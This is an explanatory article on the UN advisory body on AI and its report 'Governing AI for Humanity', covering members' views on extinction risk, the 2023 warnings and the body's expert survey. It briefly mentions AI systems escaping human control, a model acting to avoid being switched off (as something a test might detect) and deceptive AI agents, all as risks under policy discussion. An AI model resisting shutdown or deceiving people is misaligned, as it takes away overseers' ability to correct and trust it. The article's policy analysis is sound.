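# Catastrophic AI risk in the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI and its report "Governing AI for Humanity"

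## What the advisory body was and what it was asked to do

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts whom United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 to advise on how countries might govern AI together. It published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its work covered a wide range of issues, including biased software, autonomous weapons, jobs, energy use, poor countries' access to computing power, and the possibility that AI could do harm on a scale from which societies might not recover.

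Guterres first proposed such a body in the 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, before ChatGPT existed. He set it up only after a year in which prominent AI scientists and executives had begun to warn publicly about human extinction.

### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the chance of sudden or irreversible harm on a very large scale. Such harm could come from misuse, such as a terrorist group building a pathogen with an AI model's help, or from an accident, such as a faulty system bringing down a continent's power grid. It could also come from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

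Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive and could recover. Loss of control over AI could cause harm of any size, though many of the researchers who worry about extinction from AI think it is the main way extinction could happen. Discrimination, surveillance and false information can also hurt enormous numbers of people, but they usually fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk because the harm is mostly gradual.

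A handful of small university institutes and non-profits specialise in research on existential risk. They study hazards that could end or cripple civilisation, typically engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was a member of the UN body.

### The warnings of 2023

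In March 2023, Elon Musk and many people working in the field signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

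The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* deliberately kept it short. They wrote in its preamble that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement included nothing about how extinction would happen, how likely it was or what anyone should do, which made it easy to sign but hard to act on. Some observers doubted the motives behind it, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The members of the UN body linked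 to the statement in a footnote where they mentioned "extinction" in the summary of the United Nations' final report.

Guterres responded within a fortnight, opening with AI when he presented a policy paper on disinformation in New York on 12 June. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he noted that scientists and experts had called AI "an existential threat to humanity" and said, "We must take those warnings seriously." He added that the arrival of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) must not distract from "the damage digital technology is already doing to our world", by which he meant hate and lies online. When a reporter asked him to weigh the dangers against the benefits, he said that the central problem was the possible removal of human agency. He spoke of avoiding "a monster that nobody will be able to control", and repeated that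 future catastrophe should not draw attention away from present harm.

At this briefing Guterres also said that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. His remarks were more guarded than headlines such as New India Abroad's *UN Secretary-General calls for AI watchdog* suggested. Asked to expand, he praised the IAEA as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited", and stressed that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such a body. He could appoint advisers on his own authority, and he announced that he would do so after the September summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development targets for 2030.

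He went further in July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that failing to act on them would be a dereliction of duty towards present and future generations. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models for it, each with a different job. The IAEA inspects, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises research for governments and has no power over anyone. The "agency" discussed in these months could therefore have been anything from an inspectorate to a committee of scientists, although Guterres did want it to administer agreed "mechanisms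 of monitoring and governance".

He acknowledged that powerful models were already in the public's hands, that AI tools can cross borders while leaving very little trace, and that private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Each of these points counts against simply copying the IAEA, whose inspectors look for physical material. The advisory body was to be "a first step" and would report on the options by the end of the year.

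By the launch on 26 October, the emphasis had shifted. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres spoke mostly about development and the concentration of AI expertise in a few companies and countries. He introduced the dangers with the words "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", then discussed misuse that undermines trust, social cohesion and democracy. He did not mention an agency. A short press statement is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, and he had emphasized present harms since June, but this was the brief the members heard at the start. He asked them for preliminary recommendations in three areas: international governance, a shared understanding of risks and challenges, and opportunities to use AI to speed up progress on the development goals.

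### The terms of reference

The body's formal mandate is one page long and appears as an annex to the final report. It provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a member secretary, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Two co-chairs and an executive committee were to lead the group for an initial year, which the Secretary-General could extend.

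All members served in a personal capacity, so a Microsoft executive or a Saudi parliamentarian on the body could not commit her company or country to anything. This made frank discussion easier among people whose governments were at odds, but it also meant that no state had agreed to the positions the members reached.

The members had to deliver a first report by 31 December 2023 with "a high-level analysis of options" for international governance. A second report was due by 31 August 2024, after feedback on the first. Under the terms, it "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. An agency was the only new institution that the terms mentioned, so the members could hardly ignore the idea, but they were not required to propose one and did not do so.

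The mandate invited the members to consider a strong institution, but other clauses in effect told them to leave alone most of what such an institution would have to affect. The members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to build on existing platforms and UN entities where they could. They also had to "fully respect" current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Nobody defined "industry prerogatives", but on an ordinary reading they would include a company's freedom to decide what it trains, whom it lets into its laboratories and when it releases a model. An agency with powers of inspection would limit all of these freedoms.

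The body's terms of reference do not mention catastrophic risk, existential risk or loss of control. The word "risks" occurs once, in the sentence about the members' fields of expertise. The mandate neither required the body to write about extreme harm nor ruled it out, which left the decision to the members.

The body's funding had to come from outside the regular UN budget. While it was still recruiting members, the UN appealed for contributions to the body's work and to its small secretariat, which sat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Eleven governments gave support, including those of the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other donors were the European Union, the international organisation of French-speaking countries and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The donors did not include the United States,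 China or any AI company. The members said they could not have done their work without this support.

The body had no legal force. Its terms gave it no power to demand information from companies, set rules or settle questions between states. Its reports went to the Secretary-General and the member states for consideration, and governments were free to adopt, rewrite or ignore its proposals. The members acknowledged this in the final report, writing that any decision to begin a formal process towards an agency would "naturally" lie with member states. The body's practical route to influence was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments were negotiating for a UN summit in September 2024. Guterres had said at the launch that the recommendations would feed into those talks.

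### Members, meetings and consultations

The UN first planned a smaller group of up to 32 experts, according to its public call for candidates, the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Member states could nominate people, individuals could respond to the call, and the Secretary-General chose the members. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, while the United Nations' draft slides *Governing AI for Humanity* report more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures may be right, since one person can receive several nominations. By either figure, roughly one candidate in fifty was selected.

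The 39 members came from 33 countries. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list released at the launch, includes two professors from China, the director of a university AI centre in Moscow, three Americans, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome, and the head of a digital rights group in Pakistan. Five members held posts at the technology companies Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Tallinn was the only member the UN listed with a post at an existential-risk centre, but members from other institutions held strong views on extreme risks, some worried and others sceptical.

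The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Alphabet. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center were co-rapporteurs, who in UN practice are responsible for drafting reports. The member secretary was presumably Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, since his office housed the secretariat. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* records that Gill had earlier represented India at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and written a doctorate on nuclear learning in multilateral forums, so the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons would have been familiar to him.

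The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after the launch. Their first in-person plenary was six weeks later, in New York on 7 and 8 December, and the interim report came out that same month. Two more plenaries followed, in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore at the end of May. The members also held more than a hundred virtual discussions. The schedule was fast for an unpaid group with other jobs, and it left little time for original research on disputed questions such as how likely we are to lose control of AI.

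"Governing AI for Humanity" reports that the body received more than 250 written submissions, held over 40 meetings with governments, UN entities and other groups, and polled about 350 experts on risks and about 120 on opportunities. Consultations in 2024 included stops in Davos, Brussels, Moscow, Riyadh and Silicon Valley, and a four-day visit to China by the technology envoy's office.

The members also held "deep dives", expert sessions on single issues with more than 500 participants in all. They reported 18 sessions, though their annex lists 19, on 15 subjects. Three were on peace and security, and agriculture and standards had two each. Education, children, gender, health, faith, data and the future of work each had one. No session had catastrophic risk, loss of control or the safety of advanced AI as its title. The list shows which subjects the organisers thought deserved their own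 session, but not how much time each matter received. Participants may well have raised these risks under peace and security, or in the session on open-source models and the direction of the technology.

The final report appeared on 19 September 2024, nineteen days after its submission deadline and three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact. That was too little time for more than 190 governments to renegotiate the compact, so any effect the body had on it must have come mainly through the interim report and briefings during the negotiations.

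### A majority consensus

The terms of reference contained no voting rule. At the front of the final report, the members described the outcome as "a majority consensus" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", probably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". None of the report's seven annexes contains a dissent, a minority statement or a count of who supported what.

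Readers cannot tell from the report's text alone whether a cautious sentence on extinction is the settled view of most of the 39 members or a compromise between two camps. They also cannot attribute a passage to Tallinn or Manyika just because both were members. Evidence of individual members' views on extreme risks has to come from what they said and wrote under their own names.

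## Who argued for and against giving extreme risks priority

Jaan Tallinn had spent years campaigning on existential risk and donating to the cause before he joined the advisory body. He became known as a programmer who led much of the software engineering for the file-sharing application Kazaa and the internet-calling service Skype, as Chace recounts in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*. His United Nations biography names him as a co-founder of both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. According to the institute's profile page, *Jaan Tallinn*, he was on its board and that of the Center for AI Safety while he advised the UN. In 2023, the institute had published the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement.

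Tallinn also invested in the companies that worried him. He put money into DeepMind and Anthropic at an early stage, according to Hsu in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, and he discussed his stakes in AI companies on the Future of Life Institute's *Special*, a podcast episode on the proposed pause. He asked for a halt that would have held back a company he had backed, which counts against the view that the extinction warnings were a sales pitch. However, his investments had also helped fund the AI race he wanted to slow.

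Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, was the other member with a clear public record on extinction. He spoke at the Security Council's AI debate in July 2023, where Guterres also raised existential risk. Zeng warned that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. He said of the long term that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humans" (superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything). He wanted people to keep the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons and the UN to produce an international framework for AI. His United Nations biography says he also leads a network on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, so he belonged to the development camp as well.

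### Who signed the warnings

At least four of the 39 members signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories, as it stood in October 2024, includes Tallinn, Zeng, Mira Murati of OpenAI and the co-chair James Manyika of Alphabet. The other co-chair, Carme Artigas, is not among the several hundred names displayed. A few other signatories had UN ties but were not members of the advisory body, including Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the UN, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

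Fewer members appear to have signed the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The IET, Britain's professional body for engineers, named Tallinn among the notable signatories in *Experts call for a pause on out of control AI race*. He is tenth among the first 237 signatories in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of an early list, and no other member of the advisory body is among them. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, so other members may have signed later.

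That difference is unsurprising given the two texts. Murati and Manyika could endorse a sentence about extinction without changing anything their companies did, but signing the pause letter would have meant asking their own colleagues to stop work on the next model.

A member's missing signature on the extinction statement is poor evidence of scepticism. Several members held government posts, and officials tend not to sign open letters. Natasha Crampton, who ran Microsoft's responsible AI office, did not sign, although two more senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, did. Nazneen Rajani, who had led research at Hugging Face on safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend), did not sign either. Nor did the Franciscan ethicist Paolo Benanti, but in 2025 he signed a much stronger statement from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories called for a ban on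 developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Benanti may have changed his mind in those two years, or perhaps nobody asked him to sign in 2023.

Signing the extinction statement does not show much about a person's priorities either, because the statement does not compare extinction with discrimination, surveillance or poverty. Manyika, who had been vice chair of President Obama's Global Development Council, could consistently have believed that AI might kill everyone and that a UN report should be mostly about development.

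### Members who worked on present harms

Other members had spent their careers working on harm that AI and digital technology were already causing. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, audits the collections of images and text that companies and universities use to train models. In 2020 she and Vinay Prabhu showed that a widely used image collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had racist and misogynist slurs among its labels, which models trained on it could learn to apply to people. The university then withdrew the collection.

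Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office and its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 document that set out five protections for people subject to automated decisions, including safeguards against algorithmic discrimination and the option of reaching a person. Marietje Schaake, one of the two rapporteurs, had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years and wrote a monthly Financial Times column. Her book *The Tech Coup*, about the power technology companies have taken from democratic governments, came out in the same month as the final report. Nighat Dad worked in Pakistan on privacy, free speech and online violence against women.

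Four members had worked on the recommendation on the ethics of AI adopted in 2021 by the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to the United Nations biographies, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem led the experts who drafted it, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim and Zeng were part of that expert group, and Virginia Dignum advised on putting it into practice. Four members are also known to have signed the extinction statement, and Zeng is in both groups.

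Birhane's audits and Nelson's blueprint are evidence of what they thought was worth years of work. These careers don't show that the members dismissed extreme risks, since someone who spends her career studying biased data may still want others to study loss of control.

Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, had opposed the pause campaign in a published reply to the March letter, written with five colleagues. *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI, but Instead Prioritize Multidisciplinary Research and AI Governance* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023) called for more multidisciplinary work and better rules while research continued.

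The two sides were closer than the titles suggest. The letter's signatories asked for "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever larger models, not a halt to AI research in general. They wanted research to turn towards making existing systems safer and easier to understand. They also asked for new regulators, outside audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research, all of which fall under "AI governance". The two sides disagreed mainly over whether a handful of companies should stop training their largest models while governments caught up.

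Dignum has continued to stress human choice since then. In July 2026 she appeared on a podcast called "The Myth of AI Inevitability", which the Carnegie Council's *Virginia Dignum* introduces with the line that AI "doesn't happen to us". Tallinn could agree with that, because a pause only makes sense if people can choose AI's course. The letter's signatories pointed out that societies had already held back human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes.

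These members already knew one another before October 2023 and would have known one another's arguments. Tallinn and Dignum had both served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Tallinn, Zeng and Arisa Ema, a Tokyo researcher who studies how technology and society affect each other, appear together on the website of ICGAI, another AI governance initiative.

### The case for extreme risks first

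The argument for starting with extreme risks is that people would have no chance to correct the rules after an extinction. With most technologies, people find out what goes wrong, compensate the victims and rewrite the rules. Air travel became safe because people learned from crashes. If loss of control over AI could cause extinction or permanently end human control of the world, the rules would have to work the first time, so governments would have to write them before the evidence was complete.

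When the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, drew a comparison with COVID-19. He said in the press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard. His point about lead time is a good one, because even the advisory body, which had no powers, took three years to get from proposal to first meeting. A treaty or a new organisation would take longer, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

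The comparison with pandemics is less helpful when it comes to evidence. Epidemics had killed tens of millions of people before 2020, and virologists knew roughly how the next one would start. In 2023 nobody had a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen or how bad they get.

Supporters of the argument often reply with expected values, multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the loss. For illustration, if AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives, before counting the generations who would never be born. A risk of that size would deserve a great deal of a UN body's time. But if the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would fall to eight thousand lives, and many ordinary problems are worse. Most of the argument depends on which probability is closer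 to the truth, and there is no agreed method for telling.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he signed the pause letter to alert the public that AI was accelerating at the expense of this principle. He added that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but changed his mind because AI had progressed faster than he expected.

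### The case for present harms first

People who put present harms first can point to victims. A researcher can count how often a face-recognition system misidentifies women with dark skin, a court can hear from a man police arrested because of a false match, and a regulator can check a year later whether a new rule helped. None of this is possible for an event that has not happened. Governments have limited money and staff, so it is reasonable to spend them where the damage is visible and the remedy can be tested.

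The harm can also be irreversible for the person who suffers it, as when someone dies because a hospital's software ranked her as low priority. The argument for giving extreme risks priority depends on humanity as a whole being unable to recover, and it can sound cold to people who have already lost something.

Many in this camp fear distraction, and some said so as soon as the pause letter appeared. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four AI experts had voiced concern after finding their work in the letter's notes. The notes cited both a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that might escape human control. Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which did not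 ease suspicions about the letter's motives.

Commercial motives explain less of the support for prioritizing extreme risks than some critics thought. A company may well gain from saying that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, or from rules that only large firms can afford to follow, but most signatories of the extinction statement are academics with no model to sell. A subtler complaint about self-interest applies to them too. A professor can sign a statement about extinction without changing how her laboratory operates, but dealing with biased data or exploited workers might require such changes.

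Hendrycks argued that there was no need to choose. He counted bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and said that societies could manage several at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". His argument is more plausible for a whole society than for a committee with less than a year to work. Still, the advisory body's list of "deep dives" does not suggest that extreme risks crowded out everything else.

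The present-harms position gives good guidance on problems that repeat. But it requires documented harm, and nobody can document the harm from a new kind of event before it happens, so for a problem that might happen once, the position amounts to a decision to wait.

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in a 2022 conference paper, also cited in the pause letter's notes, that concerns about present harms and extreme risks overlap. They treated current and near-term AI as a possible "existential risk factor", something that makes other disasters more likely. One example would be false information that weakens a country's response to a pandemic. Dori-Hacohen later signed the extinction statement. If they are right, a UN body that reduced some of today's harms would also reduce extreme risk, although it would still lack a solution for a future system that nobody could control.

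### The case for access and development first

For many governments, the most pressing problem with AI in 2023 was their lack of access to it. According to the members' final report, seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives it counted outside the UN, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none. Those 118 governments had no part in writing the rules and little of the computing power or expertise needed to build their own systems.

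Several members of the advisory body had worked on expanding access to technology in developing countries. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye oversaw the purchase of Senegal's supercomputer and helped to draft the African Union's AI strategy, according to the United Nations. Craig Ramlal, who heads a control systems group at the University of the West Indies, helped to develop ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic and advised Caribbean governments on open data. Sharad Sharma co-founded the think tank behind India Stack, a set of public digital systems. Finding equipment for a country that cannot easily afford it probably changes how a person views proposals to slow technology down.

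When he launched the body, Guterres said that AI could let developing economies leapfrog outdated technologies and bring services directly to the people who need them most (quoted in Trinity College Dublin's *Appointment to UN AI Advisory Body*). Kriti Sharma, founder of the organisation AI for Good, had made a similar point in response to the extinction statement. She told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that the signatories were right to recognise the risks, but that AI could also help underserved communities get justice and health care.

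The strongest version of this argument is about lives as well as fairness. If a diagnostic tool could prevent deaths in places with few doctors, each year of delay means more people die, though their deaths will get little publicity. Another argument is about legitimacy. Extinction would kill everyone, so people in Senegal and Trinidad have as much at stake in AI safety as anyone, yet they have almost no influence over the companies whose decisions matter most. Someone who cares about extreme risks should find that troubling, and should also worry that governments left out of the negotiations will feel free to ignore the result.

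"Access" to AI can mean very different things. A crop-disease model on a farmer's phone adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe. Free access to the most capable models, without safeguards, would help farmers and scientists but might also help someone who wanted to make a pathogen. Development advocates can support the first kind of access without supporting the second, but they need to specify which they mean.

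### Timescale

Zeng and the pause letter's signatories did not see extreme risks as only a distant concern, so the common description of this dispute as near term versus long term is misleading. Zeng told the Security Council that near-term AI also carried a risk of extinction. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop "immediately", and they asked readers about dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation.

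Development takes decades by comparison. A country that starts training engineers and building data centres today may need twenty years to catch up, if it ever does, so the position that puts access first could have the longest time horizon of all.

The two sides differ largely in when they expect to be able to correct a mistake. People who think AI will improve gradually, with small accidents before big ones, can base rules on present harms and tighten them as new problems appear. Those who expect a sudden jump in ability cannot count on useful warnings. Diplomats cannot settle this disagreement through better wording because it is about how the technology will develop.

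### The standard of evidence

The two sides disagree most sharply over who bears the burden of proof. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter wanted shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts checking that developers followed them, so a company would have to show that its model is safe. Critics who call extinction speculative expect the people who warn about it to prove the risk, which lets companies go ahead with their models if neither side can prove its case.

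A note to the letter claimed ample legal precedent for its standard and cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But those principles only require that AI systems do not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A car meets that requirement even though people die in cars every day. The letter's standard was safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which few products meet and which no one in 2023 knew how to demonstrate for a large language model. Taken literally, it would have made the six-month pause indefinite.

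Requiring proof of an extinction risk also fails as a standard, because the proof would come too late to be useful. Tests of dangerous abilities partly solve this problem. An examiner can measure whether a model helps a beginner plan a biological attack, or acts to avoid being switched off, before either happens in the real world. Such tests can show that a danger exists more easily than they can rule it out, but they would still give sceptics something to examine and let worried people argue from more than analogy. The advisory body did not run such tests and instead surveyed experts in May 2024.

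### Whether one set of institutions could serve all three

In principle, many of the same measures could protect against both current harms and extreme risks. An auditor with the right to inspect a company's training data could check it for racist labels and for instructions on making nerve gas. Liability rules would apply whether an AI system made an unfair loan decision or caused a power failure. The pause letter's signatories asked for both kinds of protection, and for institutions that could cope with the disruption AI might bring to economies and democracies.

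The Future of Life Institute, a leading extreme-risk group, moved further towards presenting its cause as one of several. On 25 October 2023, the day before the UN launched the advisory body, it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, on "both present harms and emerging threats", asking for three policies in the United States. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in an appeal to decision-makers about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". It addressed neither letter to the advisory body.

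The overlap ends when an auditor finds something bad. If a hiring tool discriminates, a regulator in one country can order the company to fix it, which helps people there whatever other countries do. But if a model might escape human control, keeping it out of one country does not protect anybody. Someone has to be able to stop it wherever it is, which is why the letter's signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". National regulators and voluntary standards can do a great deal about present harms, but they would be enough to deal with loss of control only if every country with a leading laboratory had and enforced them, which raises the question of an international agency.

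Development needs different things, chiefly money, computers and training. A scientific panel's work on loss of control would not give a country such as Senegal more computing power. The two priorities also conflict directly over scarce resources and permission to build. The letter's signatories wanted governments to track "large pools of computational capability". In California that means monitoring a few rich companies, but a government trying to build its first large data centre may see a new barrier put up by countries that already have theirs.

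How serious that conflict is depends on where the limit is set. The pause proposed in 2023 would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which very few organisations could train. A limit that high would not have held back most developing countries at the time, and might have given them a chance to narrow the gap. It would hold them back later if their own projects reached the limit after the early leaders had passed it.

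All three camps could complain that a few technology companies had too much power. The pause letter's signatories objected to leaving decisions about civilisation to "unelected tech leaders". Schaake had made a career of criticising the power of technology companies, and governments without AI industries resented depending on the same few firms. A group of 39 people with such different priorities would have found it easier to agree on this than on how likely those companies were to cause human extinction.

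### What members said in private

Everything above comes from biographies, public speeches, publications and signatures. None of it is evidence of what anyone said in the plenaries or virtual discussions, and the final report contains no minutes of those meetings.

Ian Bremmer, the other rapporteur, founded GZERO Media, which covered the final report on the day it appeared. Its article, *The UN unveils plan for AI*, disclosed his role, went through the seven recommendations and quoted the members' shared optimism about AI. It did not report who had wanted which recommendation, or what the members had argued about during what it called "months of deliberation".

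Tallinn wanted a pause in 2023, and Dignum publicly opposed one. It is less certain whether they argued about it in Singapore. Members may have pressed harder in private than in public, particularly those who worked for companies or governments. Members may also have dropped their favourite causes to agree on a common text.

If the "majority consensus" behind the final report meant a simple majority, 20 of the 39 members were enough to approve it. The four known signatories of the extinction statement would then have needed at least 16 other members to get a strong passage on extinction into the report or to keep a weak one out.

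## What the body's survey of AI experts found

At the advisory body's request, the office of the UN technology envoy polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024, just before the last plenary in Singapore. The poll, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, gave members more than their own opinions to use in ranking the risks. Its charts appear in an annex to the final report and are the closest thing in the report to original data on how seriously experts took loss of control.

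### Respondents and questions

The envoy's office drew up the invitation list from its own and the members' contacts, including people who had taken part in the "deep dives". It kept inviting people while the poll was open, particularly from regions often left out of discussions of AI. Early respondents and regional networks suggested names. The final report does not give the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate the response rate.

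By nationality, 175 respondents came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which here means western Europe plus the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The other 173 included 67 from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, and only 13 from Eastern Europe. Americans were the largest national group, with 72 respondents, while China and Canada had 14 each. Of all respondents, 155 were women and 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

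The members called this "a strong, balanced global sample". The sample was balanced by nationality, though 57 per cent of the respondents lived in the Western group's countries. The respondents were people whom a UN office and 39 advisers knew, or whom those people recommended. They were not a random sample of AI experts, which would have been impossible to draw because no register of such experts exists. The choice of subjects for the "deep dives" may have lowered the ratings for loss of control, but the published figures do not separate session participants from other respondents.

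For the main question, respondents rated their concern that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months", from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). They gave one rating for AI harms overall and one for each of 14 areas. The envoy's office had built the list of areas on the members' vulnerability-based categories. Respondents also gave their views on the pace of AI and could write comments.

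### The ratings

Overall, 71 per cent of the experts were concerned or very concerned, and the average rating was 3.98. Half said their concern had grown in the previous three months, and almost none said it had fallen. Over the next 18 months, 74 per cent expected technical change to accelerate, and 89 per cent expected adoption to accelerate.

The percentages below add the shares of experts who answered "concerned" and "very concerned" about each of the 14 areas, so some may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

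| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
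| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

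Paragraph 22 of the final report and the report's chart use different letters for some areas, so it is safer to check these numbers by the wording of each area. The paragraph labels inequality "l" and discrimination "i", but the chart uses "l" for discrimination and "i" for intellectual property.

The questionnaire gave "loss of human control over autonomous agents" as an example of unintended autonomous actions, alongside deceptive or manipulative behaviour by AI agents. It excluded autonomous weapons from this area. Only 16 per cent of respondents were very concerned about unintended autonomous actions, and 32 per cent were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. For interactions among AI systems, the examples were sudden market crashes and trading programs that collude. Unintended autonomous actions and interactions among AI systems were the only two areas in which fewer than half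 the respondents were concerned or very concerned.

Misuse ranked much higher, with malicious use by non-state actors in fourth place. But the only examples given were "crime, terrorism", so a respondent who feared an engineered pandemic and one who feared telephone fraud would have ticked the same box. The 72 per cent therefore cannot be read as concern about catastrophic misuse. The same applies to armed conflict, where the survey gave autonomous weapons as the example and did not specify the scale of the war.

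The members slightly qualified the low result for unintended harms. They noted that one in six respondents very concerned about such harms expected agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks with some independence) to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Based on the chart's percentages, that is roughly 10 to 15 people.

Technical knowledge made little difference to the ratings. Respondents who had trained or developed AI were slightly less concerned about most areas, but their average on autonomous actions was within a tenth of a point of everyone else's. Women gave higher ratings than men in all 14 areas. The gap was about 0.6 points for discrimination and for human rights violations, and 0.25 for autonomous actions.

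### Loss of control as a rich-country worry

Poll respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it, with averages of 3.28 and 2.95. This is some evidence against the view that loss of control preoccupies rich countries because they have fewer urgent problems.

Respondents from elsewhere rated autonomous actions about a third of a point higher, and their general tendency to give higher ratings accounts for only part of that gap. They gave higher ratings in 12 of the 14 areas, and the average difference across all 14 was 0.13. Subtracting that average leaves a difference of about 0.2 on autonomous actions. The only larger gap was on inaccurate information in critical fields, such as a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI.

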